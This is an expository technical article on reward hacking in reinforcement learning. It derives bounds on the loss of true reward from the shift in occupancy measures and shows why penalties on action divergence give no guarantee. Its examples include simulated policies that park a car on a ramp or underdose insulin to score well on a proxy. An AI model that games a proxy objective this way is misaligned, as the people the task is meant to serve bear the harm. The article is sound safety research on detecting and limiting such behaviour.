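# Bounding the loss of true reward from optimising a proxy by how far a policy's visited states and actions shift

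## Returns, proxies and the distribution of visited states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions in an environment. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the program's behaviour to make these numbers as high as possible over time. Designers often cannot write a rule that expresses everything they want, so they train the program on a stand-in. A program that gets very good at the stand-in may get worse at the actual job.

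A common precaution is to start from behaviour that people already know and find acceptable, and to limit how far training can move from it. Whether this also limits the loss of true reward is a mathematical question. Answering it requires a definition of "how far" and some assumption about the true reward, which nobody has managed to write down.

### Policies and returns

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule p(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and running it produces a trajectory, which is an infinite sequence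 of alternating states and actions.

Because the process never stops, a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, deals with this by shrinking the reward at step t by γᵗ. As Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note, rewards beyond a horizon on the order of 1/(1−γ) steps count for so little that cutting the trajectory there costs only a small error. For γ = 0.99 that is about a hundred steps. The return of a policy is then

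J(π,R) = (1−γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t,a_t) ],

where E_π averages over the trajectories that π produces. The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the return is an average reward per step in which early steps count most, and if all rewards lie between 0 and 1 the return does too. Many texts, Jiang and Xie's among them, leave out the factor 1−γ. With γ = 0.99 their returns are a hundred times larger, which matters when one compares bounds from different papers.

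### Proxies and reward hacking

The true reward, R, expresses what the designer wants but cannot be observed during training. The proxy reward, R̃, is the function that training optimises. It may have been written by hand or learned from data.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which cars on an on-ramp try to merge onto a highway. Most of the cars follow a model of human driving, and a trained policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The designer wants short commutes and uses the cars' mean velocity as a proxy, which seems nearly equivalent. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The highway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to brake, so mean velocity rose. Mean commute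 time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck. To use invented figures, twenty cars at 25 metres per second have a mean velocity of 25, but if one parks and the other nineteen speed up to 30, the mean rises to 28.5 even though the parked car never reaches its destination. Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies across four simulated environments, and the true reward dropped in five cases.

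Saying that the true reward "dropped" requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline is not obvious. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, tried to do without one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward, and the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2, so the pair is hackable. Nearly every pair is hackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are not hackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. They call the definition arguably too strict,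 and it cannot distinguish a proxy that does harm from one that could.

Comparing with the best possible policy is no better. Optimising a proxy will hardly ever produce a policy that is exactly optimal for the true reward, and Laidlaw (2025) remarks in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that a policy reasonably close to the optimum is probably fine. The threshold therefore has to be somewhere below the optimum.

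The base policy supplies one. This is a known policy, written π_b here, from which one measures how far training has moved; papers also call it the safe or reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, ask of it only that it perform reasonably, perhaps well below the optimum, and that it not exploit the proxy. In the traffic simulator they use an imitation of a standard model of human drivers. Reward hacking then means that someone optimises a proxy and ends up with a policy π for which

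J(π,R) < J(π_b,R).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) states the condition in this form. It takes the condition from later work by Laidlaw's group, which also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits.

The threshold has a practical meaning, since the designer could have kept the base policy and skipped the training. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect which policies count as reward hacking, because it raises both returns equally, whereas with a fixed cut-off such as "return below zero" it could change the result. The classification does depend on the base policy, and if that policy is poor, a trained policy can also be poor without counting as reward hacking. If the base policy returns 0.84 out of a possible 1, a policy at 0.83 counts as reward hacking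 and one at 0.85 does not, although the two differ little.

### Occupancy measures

The state-action occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each pair:

μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γᵗ P_π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Here P_π is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The shares sum to 1 over all pairs, so μ_π is a probability distribution. If the run ends after each step with probability 1−γ, the pair on which it ends has distribution μ_π. This description is close to the one in *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

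The state-only occupancy measure is the sum over actions, μ_π(s) = Σ_a μ_π(s,a), and it is enough to compute the return when the reward depends only on the state. The two measures are related by μ_π(s,a) = μ_π(s) · π(a|s), so dividing μ_π(s,a) by μ_π(s) recovers the policy, except in states it never reaches.

The fact on which everything else rests is that the return equals the average of the reward weighted by occupancy. The proof is a change in the order of summation. Start from the definition and write out the expectation at each step:

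J(π,R) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γᵗ · Σ_(s,a) P_π(s_t = s, a_t = a) · R(s,a).

Since R(s,a) does not depend on t, it can move outside the sum over time:

J(π,R) = Σ_(s,a) R(s,a) · [ (1−γ) · Σ_t γᵗ P_π(s_t = s, a_t = a) ].

The square bracket is μ_π(s,a), and so

J(π,R) = Σ_(s,a) μ_π(s,a) · R(s,a).

Discounting makes the infinite sum converge for any bounded reward, which permits the exchange. Cevher (2025) gives the same derivation in *Lecture 3* and attributes this step to the dominated convergence theorem.

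So the return is linear in the occupancy measure, but it is not linear in the action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway in which one policy always walks left and another always walks right. Averaging their occupancy measures corresponds to tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy throughout, so the return of the mixture is the average of the two returns. Averaging their action probabilities corresponds to tossing a coin at every step, which keeps the walker near the middle and may give a different return.

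Linearity also explains why hackability is hard to avoid. Each occupancy measure is a point with one coordinate per state-action pair. The points that policies can reach form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Each reward function defines a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions have different directions within the polytope, some small move raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

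For the loss of true reward, the useful step is to subtract one return from another:

J(π_b,R) − J(π,R) = Σ_(s,a) [ μ_b(s,a) − μ_π(s,a) ] · R(s,a),

with μ_b for the occupancy measure of the base policy. The bracket contains no reward at all. Anyone who can run both policies, in the environment or in a faithful simulator, can count their visits and estimate it, though in a large environment the estimate takes some ingenuity. All the ignorance sits in R. One can therefore assume something modest about the true reward, for instance that it stays between 0 and 1, and work out the worst loss that any such reward could produce from the measured shift. Had the return depended on policy and reward in some tangled way, this separation would fail, and knowing how far the visits had moved would say little about an unseen reward.

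### Measuring the shift

To compress the differences between two occupancy measures into one number, it helps to begin with the density ratio,

w(s,a) = μ_π(s,a) / μ_b(s,a).

A ratio of 5 means that the optimised policy spends five times as large a share of its time on that pair as the base policy does. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, use ratios of this kind to evaluate a new policy from old data. The same method works here, because multiplying each reward by w and averaging over the base policy's visits gives the optimised policy's return. As Liu and colleagues note, w is never negative and its average over the base policy's visits is 1. All this assumes the support condition, which is that the optimised policy never visits a pair that the base policy never visits. Otherwise, the ratio divides by zero.

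Three measures of difference recur in the literature, and *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) expresses each in terms of the density ratio. They are called occupancy divergences when applied to occupancy measures.

- Total variation distance is half the sum of absolute differences, ½ Σ |μ_π − μ_b|, or half the average of |w − 1| under the base policy. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of visits that has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the half, so their figures are twice as large.
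- KL divergence is the average of log w under the optimised policy, Σ μ_π log(μ_π/μ_b), with natural logarithms.
- χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the base policy, Σ (μ_π − μ_b)²/μ_b. Because w averages 1 there, this is its variance.

Suppose there are only two outcomes. The base policy visits the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, while the optimised policy visits each with probability 0.5. The density ratios are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. Total variation is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, KL is 0.5 · log 0.56 + 0.5 · log 5 ≈ 0.51, and χ² is 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1 ≈ 1.78. The first row below shows this case. The other two move the same 0.4 of visits onto an outcome that is rarer under the base policy.

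| Base policy | Optimised policy | Density ratios | Total variation | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.56, 5 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.60, 41 | 0.4 | 1.22 | 16.2 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.599, 0.401 | 0.60, 401 | 0.4 | 2.10 | 160.2 |

Total variation does not reflect the rarity. KL rises by less than 1 per row, while χ² grows about ninefold and then tenfold. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) lists the standard result that total variation is at most √(KL/2), which is at most √(½ log(1+χ²)). In the first row these three quantities are 0.40, 0.51 and 0.71. So if χ² is small, the other two divergences must be small too, but χ² can be very large even when total variation is modest. KL and χ² also depend on the order of the two policies, and the optimised policy comes first throughout.

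### A running example

A two-state process, adapted from one that Laidlaw and colleagues use, is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in state 1. At each step it either waits, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of 1. Acting moves it to state 2, where it stays for ever and earns 1 per step whatever it does. The discount factor is 0.99. The base policy acts with probability 0.05 at each step in state 1. The other policy, produced by training on a proxy, never acts. The example does not depend on which proxy it was.

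Under the base policy the agent is still in state 1 at step t with probability 0.95ᵗ. The discounted share of time there is

0.01 · Σ_t (0.99 · 0.95)ᵗ = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 0.168.

Of this, 95 per cent is waiting, or 0.160, and 5 per cent is acting, or 0.0084. The agent spends the remaining 0.832 in state 2. A balance equation in Cevher's lecture can be used to check this figure. The share of time in any state equals 1−γ times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the share of time on pairs that lead into it. The agent never starts in state 2 and can reach it only by acting or by already being there, so its share x satisfies x = 0.99 · (0.0084 + x), which again gives 0.832. The policy that never acts spends all its time waiting.

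| State-action pair | True reward | Occupancy, base policy | Occupancy, never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in state 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 1 |
| Acting in state 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0 |
| State 2, any action | 1 | 0.832 | 0 |

Multiplying rewards by occupancies and adding gives a return of 0.008 + 0.832 = 0.84 for the base policy and 0 for the policy that never acts. The second policy therefore meets the definition of reward hacking by a wide margin. Its density ratio is 1/0.160, about 6.3, on waiting and 0 on everything else, so the support condition holds. The condition would fail if the roles were reversed, because a base policy that never acts never visits state 2, and the density ratio would not be finite for a policy that does.

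## A bound that holds for every bounded reward

The loss of true reward is a sum over state-action pairs, in which the change in occupancy of each pair multiplies its reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a small total change in occupancy can produce only a small loss. Laidlaw and colleagues made this precise. For any Markov decision process, any reward function with values in [0,1] and any policy π,

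|J(π_b,R) − J(π,R)| ≤ Σ_(s,a) |μ_b(s,a) − μ_π(s,a)|.

The bound follows from Hölder's inequality. The left-hand side is the absolute value of Σ (μ_b − μ_π) · R, which is at most the largest |R| times the sum of |μ_b − μ_π|. Since |R| is at most 1, the left-hand side is at most that sum.

In the running example, the policy that never acts has 0.840 more occupancy on waiting than the base policy, 0.008 less on acting and 0.832 less in state 2. The absolute differences add up to a bound of 1.68, while the actual loss is 0.84. The bound is useless here, because two returns between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

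### The exact worst case

The slack has a simple cause. Hölder's inequality uses only the size of the reward, so it allows for rewards anywhere between −1 and 1, and half of that interval never occurs. Subtracting ½ from every reward lowers both returns by ½ and leaves the gap as it was. The shifted reward lies between −½ and ½, and the same inequality now gives

|J(π_b,R) − J(π,R)| ≤ ½ · Σ_(s,a) |μ_b(s,a) − μ_π(s,a)|,

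which is the total variation distance. If the rewards lie between m and M, subtracting their midpoint gives a ceiling of (M − m) times the total variation distance.

No smaller bound on the loss can hold for every reward in [0,1]. One reward that shows this, R*, is 1 on every state-action pair that the base policy visits more than the optimised policy does, and 0 elsewhere. The loss under R* is the total drop in occupancy on the pairs that lose visits. Both occupancy measures sum to 1, so this drop equals the total gain on the other pairs, and that amount is the total variation distance. In the running example, the true reward is R*. It is 0 on waiting, the only pair that gains visits, and 1 on everything else, so the loss and the total variation distance are both 0.84.

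Laidlaw and colleagues describe their bound as tight up to a factor of two. They take R* and its mirror image, which is 1 where the optimised policy has more visits, and show that the two gaps add up to at least Σ |μ_b − μ_π|, so at least one gap is at least half of Σ |μ_b − μ_π|. In fact each gap is exactly half, so the factor of two comes entirely from their upper bound, and centring removes it.

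### Where the bound comes from

Imitation learning researchers, who train programs to learn from an expert's demonstrations, had used the same inequality for years. They too want the learner's return to be close to the expert's under a reward that nobody has written down. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) traces the approach to work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in 2004. Abbeel and Ng's method, feature expectation matching, starts from a list of features of states and has the learner match the expert's average on each. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the returns then match too, whatever the weights. With one feature for every state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere, the averages are the occupancy measure and every reward is such a sum.

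Xu and colleagues recount that Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon drew this connection in 2016 and used it to build an algorithm called generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner trains to make the two indistinguishable.

The inequality appears in several papers from this period. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves that for rewards between −R_max and R_max, the gap in return is at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the state-action distributions. The paper defines return without the factor 1−γ. Including it makes the bound 2R_max times the distance, which is again the range of the reward times the distance. Using this bound with R_max = 1 for rewards in [0,1] brings back the extra factor of two, because the bound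 also allows for rewards between −1 and 0.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the exact constant for rewards between 0 and r_max without centring. Since the reward is never negative, replacing μ_b by the larger of μ_b and μ_π at every state-action pair cannot lower the base policy's return. The new value exceeds the optimised policy's return by at most r_max times the total excess of μ_b over μ_π, which is the total variation distance.

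So the mathematics was published about four years before Laidlaw and colleagues applied it to reward hacking. They say they are the first to study occupancy divergences for that purpose, and the known policy plays a different role in their work. An imitator tries to bring the divergence from the expert down to zero, whereas a designer whose base policy is merely acceptable wants to move away from it and has to decide how much divergence to risk for a possible improvement.

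### States without actions

When the reward depends only on the state, Laidlaw and colleagues prove the same inequality for state-only occupancy measures. After centring it reads

|J(π_b,R) − J(π,R)| ≤ ½ · Σ_s |μ_b(s) − μ_π(s)|.

This ceiling is never higher than the state-action one, because differences between actions in the same state can cancel when summed. Suppose state 2 of the running example has a left and a right button that do nothing. A policy that copies the base policy in state 1 but presses right where the base policy presses left has a state-action distance of 0.832 and a state-only distance of 0. The policy loses no reward, which matches the state-only distance.

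However, the condition on the reward must hold exactly. The base policy spends 0.168 of its time in state 1 and the policy that never acts spends all of its time there, so the state-only distance is 0.832. The actual loss is 0.840, which exceeds the ceiling by 0.008. This excess is exactly the reward the base policy earns for acting in state 1, where waiting earns nothing. The error can be much larger. In a process with a single state, all policies have the same state-only occupancy, so the ceiling would be zero however much harm some actions did.

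### From KL divergence to a ceiling

In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues compute the KL divergence (KL), which they find more stable to estimate than the total variation distance (TV). *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) proves two inequalities that convert KL into a bound on TV.

The bound mentioned earlier, TV ≤ √(KL/2), is Pinsker's inequality. The proof starts with two distributions over two outcomes, which give the first outcome probabilities p and q. Their KL is the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is at most ¼, KL is at least 4 times the integral of p − x over the same range, which is 2(p − q)². TV here is |p − q|, so KL ≥ 2·TV². For larger spaces, we can split the state-action pairs into those the base policy visits more often than the other policy does, and the rest. This grouping preserves TV and cannot increase KL, so the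 inequality still holds.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). The proof sums the smaller of the two occupancies, μ_π and μ_b, over all state-action pairs, and then does the same with the larger. The two sums are 1 − TV and 1 + TV, so their product is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least (Σ √(μ_π μ_b))², and Jensen's inequality, applied to the logarithm, shows that this square is at least e^(−KL). So 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to the inequality.

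| KL divergence | Ceiling from Pinsker | Ceiling from Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.997 |

Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter ceiling up to a KL of about 1.6. Above a KL of 2, its ceiling exceeds 1 and is uninformative, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber ceiling always stays below 1. Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber ceiling is never more than √2 times Pinsker's. For small shifts, both ceilings grow roughly as the square root of the KL, so halving either one requires a KL about four times smaller.

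The third row is the running example. The policy that never acts spends all its time waiting, where its density ratio is 6.3, so the KL is log 6.3, or about 1.83. The resulting ceilings of 0.96 and 0.92 are valid, but they add nothing if we already know that the base policy returns 0.84, because rewards are at least 0 and the loss therefore cannot exceed 0.84. If the base policy comes first in the KL, the KL is infinite because the other policy never reaches state 2, and neither inequality rules out a loss of 1.

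### Smooth rewards

Total variation distance does not depend on how similar two states are. Suppose a robot stands exactly 1.00 metres from a wall under the base policy and exactly 1.01 metres from it under the optimised policy. The two policies share no states, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound is the full range of the reward, even though few designers would care about a one-centimetre difference.

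Fan and Ramadge meet the same difficulty when they compare a real environment with a learned model of it. If both are deterministic, even a tiny error in the predicted next state gives a total variation distance of 1. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This requires a distance between state-action pairs and a Lipschitz condition on the reward, meaning that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

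Any plan for moving the probability pairs each visit of the base policy with a visit of the optimised policy at some distance d, and the rewards at the two visits differ by at most L·d. The smallest average distance any plan can achieve is the Wasserstein distance, so the loss is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. If the robot's reward changes by at most 2 per metre, the loss is at most 0.02.

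Requiring the true reward to be Lipschitz is more restrictive than requiring it to have a bounded range. Fan and Ramadge point out that a common reward in simulated robotics, velocity minus the squared size of the action, is Lipschitz as long as the actions are bounded. But a true reward that drops sharply when the robot touches the wall has a very large Lipschitz constant L, or none, and designers often worry about such drops.

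### What the proof takes for granted

The bound for [0,1] rewards has few premises, but each can fail in practice.

To use the bound, a designer who cannot write down the true reward still has to know its highest and lowest values. If ordinary driving gives a reward of up to 1 per step and a crash gives −1,000, the range is 1,001, and a shift of only 0.01 allows a loss of about 10 per step. Rescaling the reward to [0,1] only changes the units, since a loss of 0.01 on the new scale is still about 10 on the old one. If the reward has no lower bound, total variation does not limit the loss, and one needs a different divergence and different assumptions.

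**A fixed reward on the chosen state.** The true reward must be a function of the recorded state and action, and the function must be the same at every step. Suppose an inspector visits warehouse A or B each day, and a designer who wants both checked gives a reward of 1 whenever today's warehouse differs from yesterday's. One inspector picks at random on the first day and then alternates. Another picks at random on the first day and returns to the same warehouse every day. On any day, each is equally likely to be at A or B. If the record contains only the warehouse visited, the occupancy measures are identical and the ceiling on the loss is zero, yet with γ = 0.99 the returns are 0.99 and 0. Adding yesterday's warehouse to the state fixes this, and the distance and the loss are then both 0.99. A designer who does not know the true reward may well not know which facts the state must include.

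The occupancy measure has to use the same discount factor the designer uses to value outcomes. If two policies behave identically for the first thousand steps and then diverge completely, their distance at γ = 0.99 is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The bound on the loss is correspondingly small. This is correct for the discounted return, but would not reassure someone who cares about step 1,001 as much as step 1.

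The proof compares true occupancy measures, but in practice one has only samples. Estimating the distance by counting visits fails in a continuous space, because two finite samples hardly ever share a point, and when they share none the estimate is 1 even if both come from the same policy. A trained discriminator tends to underestimate the distance instead. Total variation is the largest possible difference between the two policies' average scores when the same function, with values between −½ and ½, scores the visits of both. A network can represent only some of these functions, so a weak discriminator may miss a real shift.

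Xu and colleagues analyse this trade-off for imitation learning. A richer class of discriminators misses fewer differences but needs more data, and there is a separate sampling error. For scores between −½ and ½, their term for this error is 6√(log(2/δ)/m), where m is the number of sampled pairs and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.12, more than twice a constraint of 0.05. Sampling also requires running the policy that might be harmful, so a designer would want a good simulator.

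### A cap on losses with no promise of a gain

With these premises in place, the bound works as a constraint. Someone trains on the proxy but accepts only policies whose total variation distance from the base policy is at most ε. Every policy that remains satisfies

J(π,R) ≥ J(π_b,R) − ε.

If the designer cannot tolerate a true return below C, then ε should be at most J(π_b,R) − C. This requires a rough estimate of the base policy's true return, which may come from experience with that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences, and a limit of ε on that sum caps the loss at ε/2.

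Suppose C is 0.74 in the running example, so ε is 0.10. Among policies that act with a fixed probability in state 1, the constraint allows probabilities from about 0.028 to 0.136, with returns from 0.74 to 0.94. The best policy acts at once and returns 1, but its distance from the base policy is 0.16, so the constraint excludes it. Raising ε to 0.16 would admit it, but would also admit policies that return only 0.68. Because the inequality is symmetric, the constraint limits how much a policy can gain as much as it limits how much it can lose.

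The proxy does not appear in the inequality or its proof. The bound is the same for a carefully designed proxy and a random one, because it holds for every true reward in [0,1], including 1 − R̃, the opposite of the proxy R̃. If 1 − R̃ were the true reward, each gain on the proxy would be an equal loss of true reward.

For the same reason, the bound cannot guarantee an improvement. Whenever the optimised policy's occupancy measure differs from the base policy's, the optimised policy does worse than the base policy under the reward R* and better by the same amount under 1 − R*. Both rewards lie in [0,1], and measuring the shift cannot show which is the true one. The best guarantee is therefore a change of zero, which the designer gets by keeping the base policy. Even a tight constraint allows reward hacking, in the sense that the optimised policy can end below the base policy, though by at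 most ε. Guaranteeing a gain requires an assumption that relates the proxy to the true reward.

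## Closeness in actions and closeness in visited states

A designer has to estimate occupancy measures from samples. Action probabilities are much easier to compare, because each policy supplies π(a|s) directly. One can run the optimised policy, compare the two policies' action probabilities in every state it reaches, and average the results. With KL as the measure, this average is

K = Σ_s μ_π(s) · Σ_a π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) ),

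the action KL. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise it, as Laidlaw and colleagues note.

If K is small, an observer watching a typical step could hardly tell the policies apart, but they can end up in different states. In the running example, the policy that never acts waits with probability 1 where the base policy waits with probability 0.95. It spends all its time in that state, so K is log(1/0.95), or 0.051. Its return is 0, while the base policy's is 0.84. The small difference in actions recurs at every step, so the base policy has only a 0.6 per cent chance of still waiting after a hundred steps.

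Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in a simulator where a policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the cost of the insulin. At each step, the optimised policy is only somewhat more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin. But the effects of the doses on glucose accumulate, and the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range.

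### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for how differences in single actions add up to a difference in return. They wanted to know when changing a policy is sure to improve it, but the formula holds for any two policies.

It needs three quantities. V_b(s) is the return from starting in state s and following the base policy. Q_b(s,a) is the return from taking action a first and following the base policy afterwards, so Q_b(s,a) = (1−γ)R(s,a) + γ·E[V_b(s′)]. The advantage A_b(s,a) = Q_b(s,a) − V_b(s) is what a single departure from the base policy gains. The performance difference lemma then states that

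J(π,R) − J(π_b,R) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_(s,a) μ_π(s,a) · A_b(s,a).

To prove it, we write J(π,R) as Σ_t γᵗ·E_π[(1−γ)R(s_t,a_t)] and add and subtract V_b(s_t) inside each expectation. We take the added V_b(s_0) out of the sum. Its mean is J(π_b,R), because both policies start from the same distribution. We move every other added copy back one step, so the expression inside the expectation at step t becomes (1−γ)R(s_t,a_t) + γV_b(s_{t+1}) − V_b(s_t). Averaging over the next state turns this into A_b(s_t,a_t), so J(π,R) − J(π_b,R) = Σ_t γᵗ·E_π[A_b(s_t,a_t)]. Grouping the sum by state-action pair gives each pair the weight μ_π/(1−γ).

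In the running example, V_b is 0.84 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Waiting once in state 1 and then following the base policy returns 0.99 · 0.84 ≈ 0.832, so the advantage of waiting is −0.0084, and a single wait loses a hundredth of the return. The policy that never acts waits at every step, so the lemma multiplies this loss by 1/(1−γ) = 100, which gives the full loss of 0.84.

The lemma weights the advantages by how often the optimised policy visits each state, and Kakade and Langford point out that this creates a "measure mismatch". Someone with only records of the base policy would average the advantages over the states that policy visits. State 1 accounts for 17 per cent of those visits, so the predicted loss is 0.14, a sixth of the true loss. The prediction is accurate only for small changes to the policy. A policy that follows the base policy nine times out of ten and otherwise refuses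 to act has a predicted loss of 0.0141 and an actual loss of 0.0154.

### The factor of 1/(1−γ)

The lemma turns a limit on action divergence into a limit on lost return. Under the base policy's own action probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero. The optimised policy's average advantage in state s is therefore Σ_a [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] · Q_b(s,a). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does Q_b, and the sum cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two action distributions in that state, written TV_s. Hence

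|J(π,R) − J(π_b,R)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s μ_π(s) · TV_s.

In the running example, TV_s is 0.05 in state 1, so the upper bound is 100 · 0.05 = 5, which is useless because the return cannot exceed 1.

The factor allows for actions whose consequences never fade. If actions had no effect on later states, the values Q_b of two actions in the same state would differ by only 1−γ times the difference in their rewards. The factor would cancel, and the loss would be at most the average of TV_s. If the effects of any single action died out within ten steps, the factor would be at most 10. In the running example, the two values in state 1 are 0.832 and 1, which differ by 0.168, and 100 · 0.05 · 0.168 is exactly the loss of 0.84. Q_b depends on the true reward, but a designer who cannot write that reward down may still know that mistakes in a given environment are easy to undo, which would justify a smaller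 factor.

Xu and colleagues reach the same factor without using rewards, proving that the total variation distance between two occupancy measures is at most 1/(1−γ) times the average of TV_s. When two policies' action distributions differ at one step, their next-state distributions differ by at most the same amount. Running one policy from two starting distributions never moves them further apart, so later steps cannot enlarge this difference, but they may preserve it. If they do, its discounted total is γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1−γ), times its original size. The difference in the actions themselves adds 1 to this factor, making it 1/(1−γ).

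Their average is over the expert's states, though the proof works for either policy's states. In the running example, the average of TV_s over the base policy's states is 0.168 · 0.05 = 0.0084. Multiplying this by 100 gives 0.84, which is exactly the distance between the occupancy measures, so no factor smaller than 100 can hold in general.

A difference at a single step can cause a loss of this kind. Xu and colleagues describe an environment with one decision, after which the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of either 1 or −1 per step. One policy picks the good state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99 the first step carries a hundredth of the weight, so the average of TV_s is only 0.0005. The returns differ by 0.099, close to the ceiling of 0.1, which is doubled because the rewards span 2.

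### One limit for every environment

No single limit on the action KL, however low, avoids the problem in every environment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in Proposition 3.1 that for any limit and any δ above 0, there is an environment in which a policy within the limit has a return at least 1 − δ below the base policy's.

The proof uses a two-state environment like the running example. Take δ = 0.1 and an action KL of 0.01. The base policy then acts with probability 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 0.00995, at each step, and the nearby policy never acts. The construction sets γ to about 0.9995, giving a horizon of 2,000 steps. The base policy needs about a hundred steps on average to leave state 1, so it spends most of its discounted time in state 2 and returns about 0.95, above the required 0.90. The nearby policy returns 0. With a KL limit one-tenth as large, a horizon roughly ten times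 as long produces the same loss.

The proposition also covers the opposite problem, where the optimal policy can be arbitrarily far from a base policy. If the base policy acts with a tiny probability q, the optimal policy's action KL is (1−γ) · log(1/q), because the optimal policy acts at once and so spends a share 1−γ of its time in state 1. This KL grows without limit as q approaches 0, although at γ = 0.9995 even an action KL of 1 requires q = e^(−2000).

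Such a policy is also far away in occupancy, because it spends its time in a state that the base policy hardly ever reaches. The second half alone is therefore not an argument for occupancy measures. The problem with limiting action KL is that the same limit can allow the loss of nearly all the return from one base policy and rule out any useful improvement on another. A limit on the total variation distance between occupancy measures caps the loss at the same level in both cases.

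### Why a penalty on actions gives no guarantee

In practice, designers usually subtract a penalty from the proxy return and train on the result, rather than impose a hard limit. Laidlaw and colleagues extended their argument to a broad class of such penalties in 2025. An f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average under Q of f(P/Q), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL, χ² and total variation are examples. To form the penalty, any f-divergence between action distributions is averaged over the optimised policy's visits, as in K, and any strictly increasing function g with g(0) = 0 is applied to the average, such as multiplication by a positive coefficient. The penalised objective is the gain in proxy return over the base policy minus this penalty.

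A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions the base policy visits. By the theorem, for any r between 0 and 1 there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy has a positive penalised objective but a lower true return than the base policy. The base policy's penalised objective is zero, so the harmful policy scores higher.

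The environment has four states. A, B and D are permanent, while one of the two actions in state C leads to D. The base policy takes that action with probability 1−γ at each step and the harmful policy with probability 2(1−γ). For r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 the figures are:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Occupancy, base policy | Occupancy, harmful policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
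| B | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

The base policy returns 0 under both rewards. The harmful policy gains 0.083 on the proxy and loses 0.083 of true reward. In state C, its action probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, compared with the base policy's 0.99 and 0.01. This is a KL of 0.0039, or 0.00033 after weighting by the time spent in C. A KL penalty would need a coefficient above 254 to make this policy score below zero, and about 2,600 at γ = 0.999.

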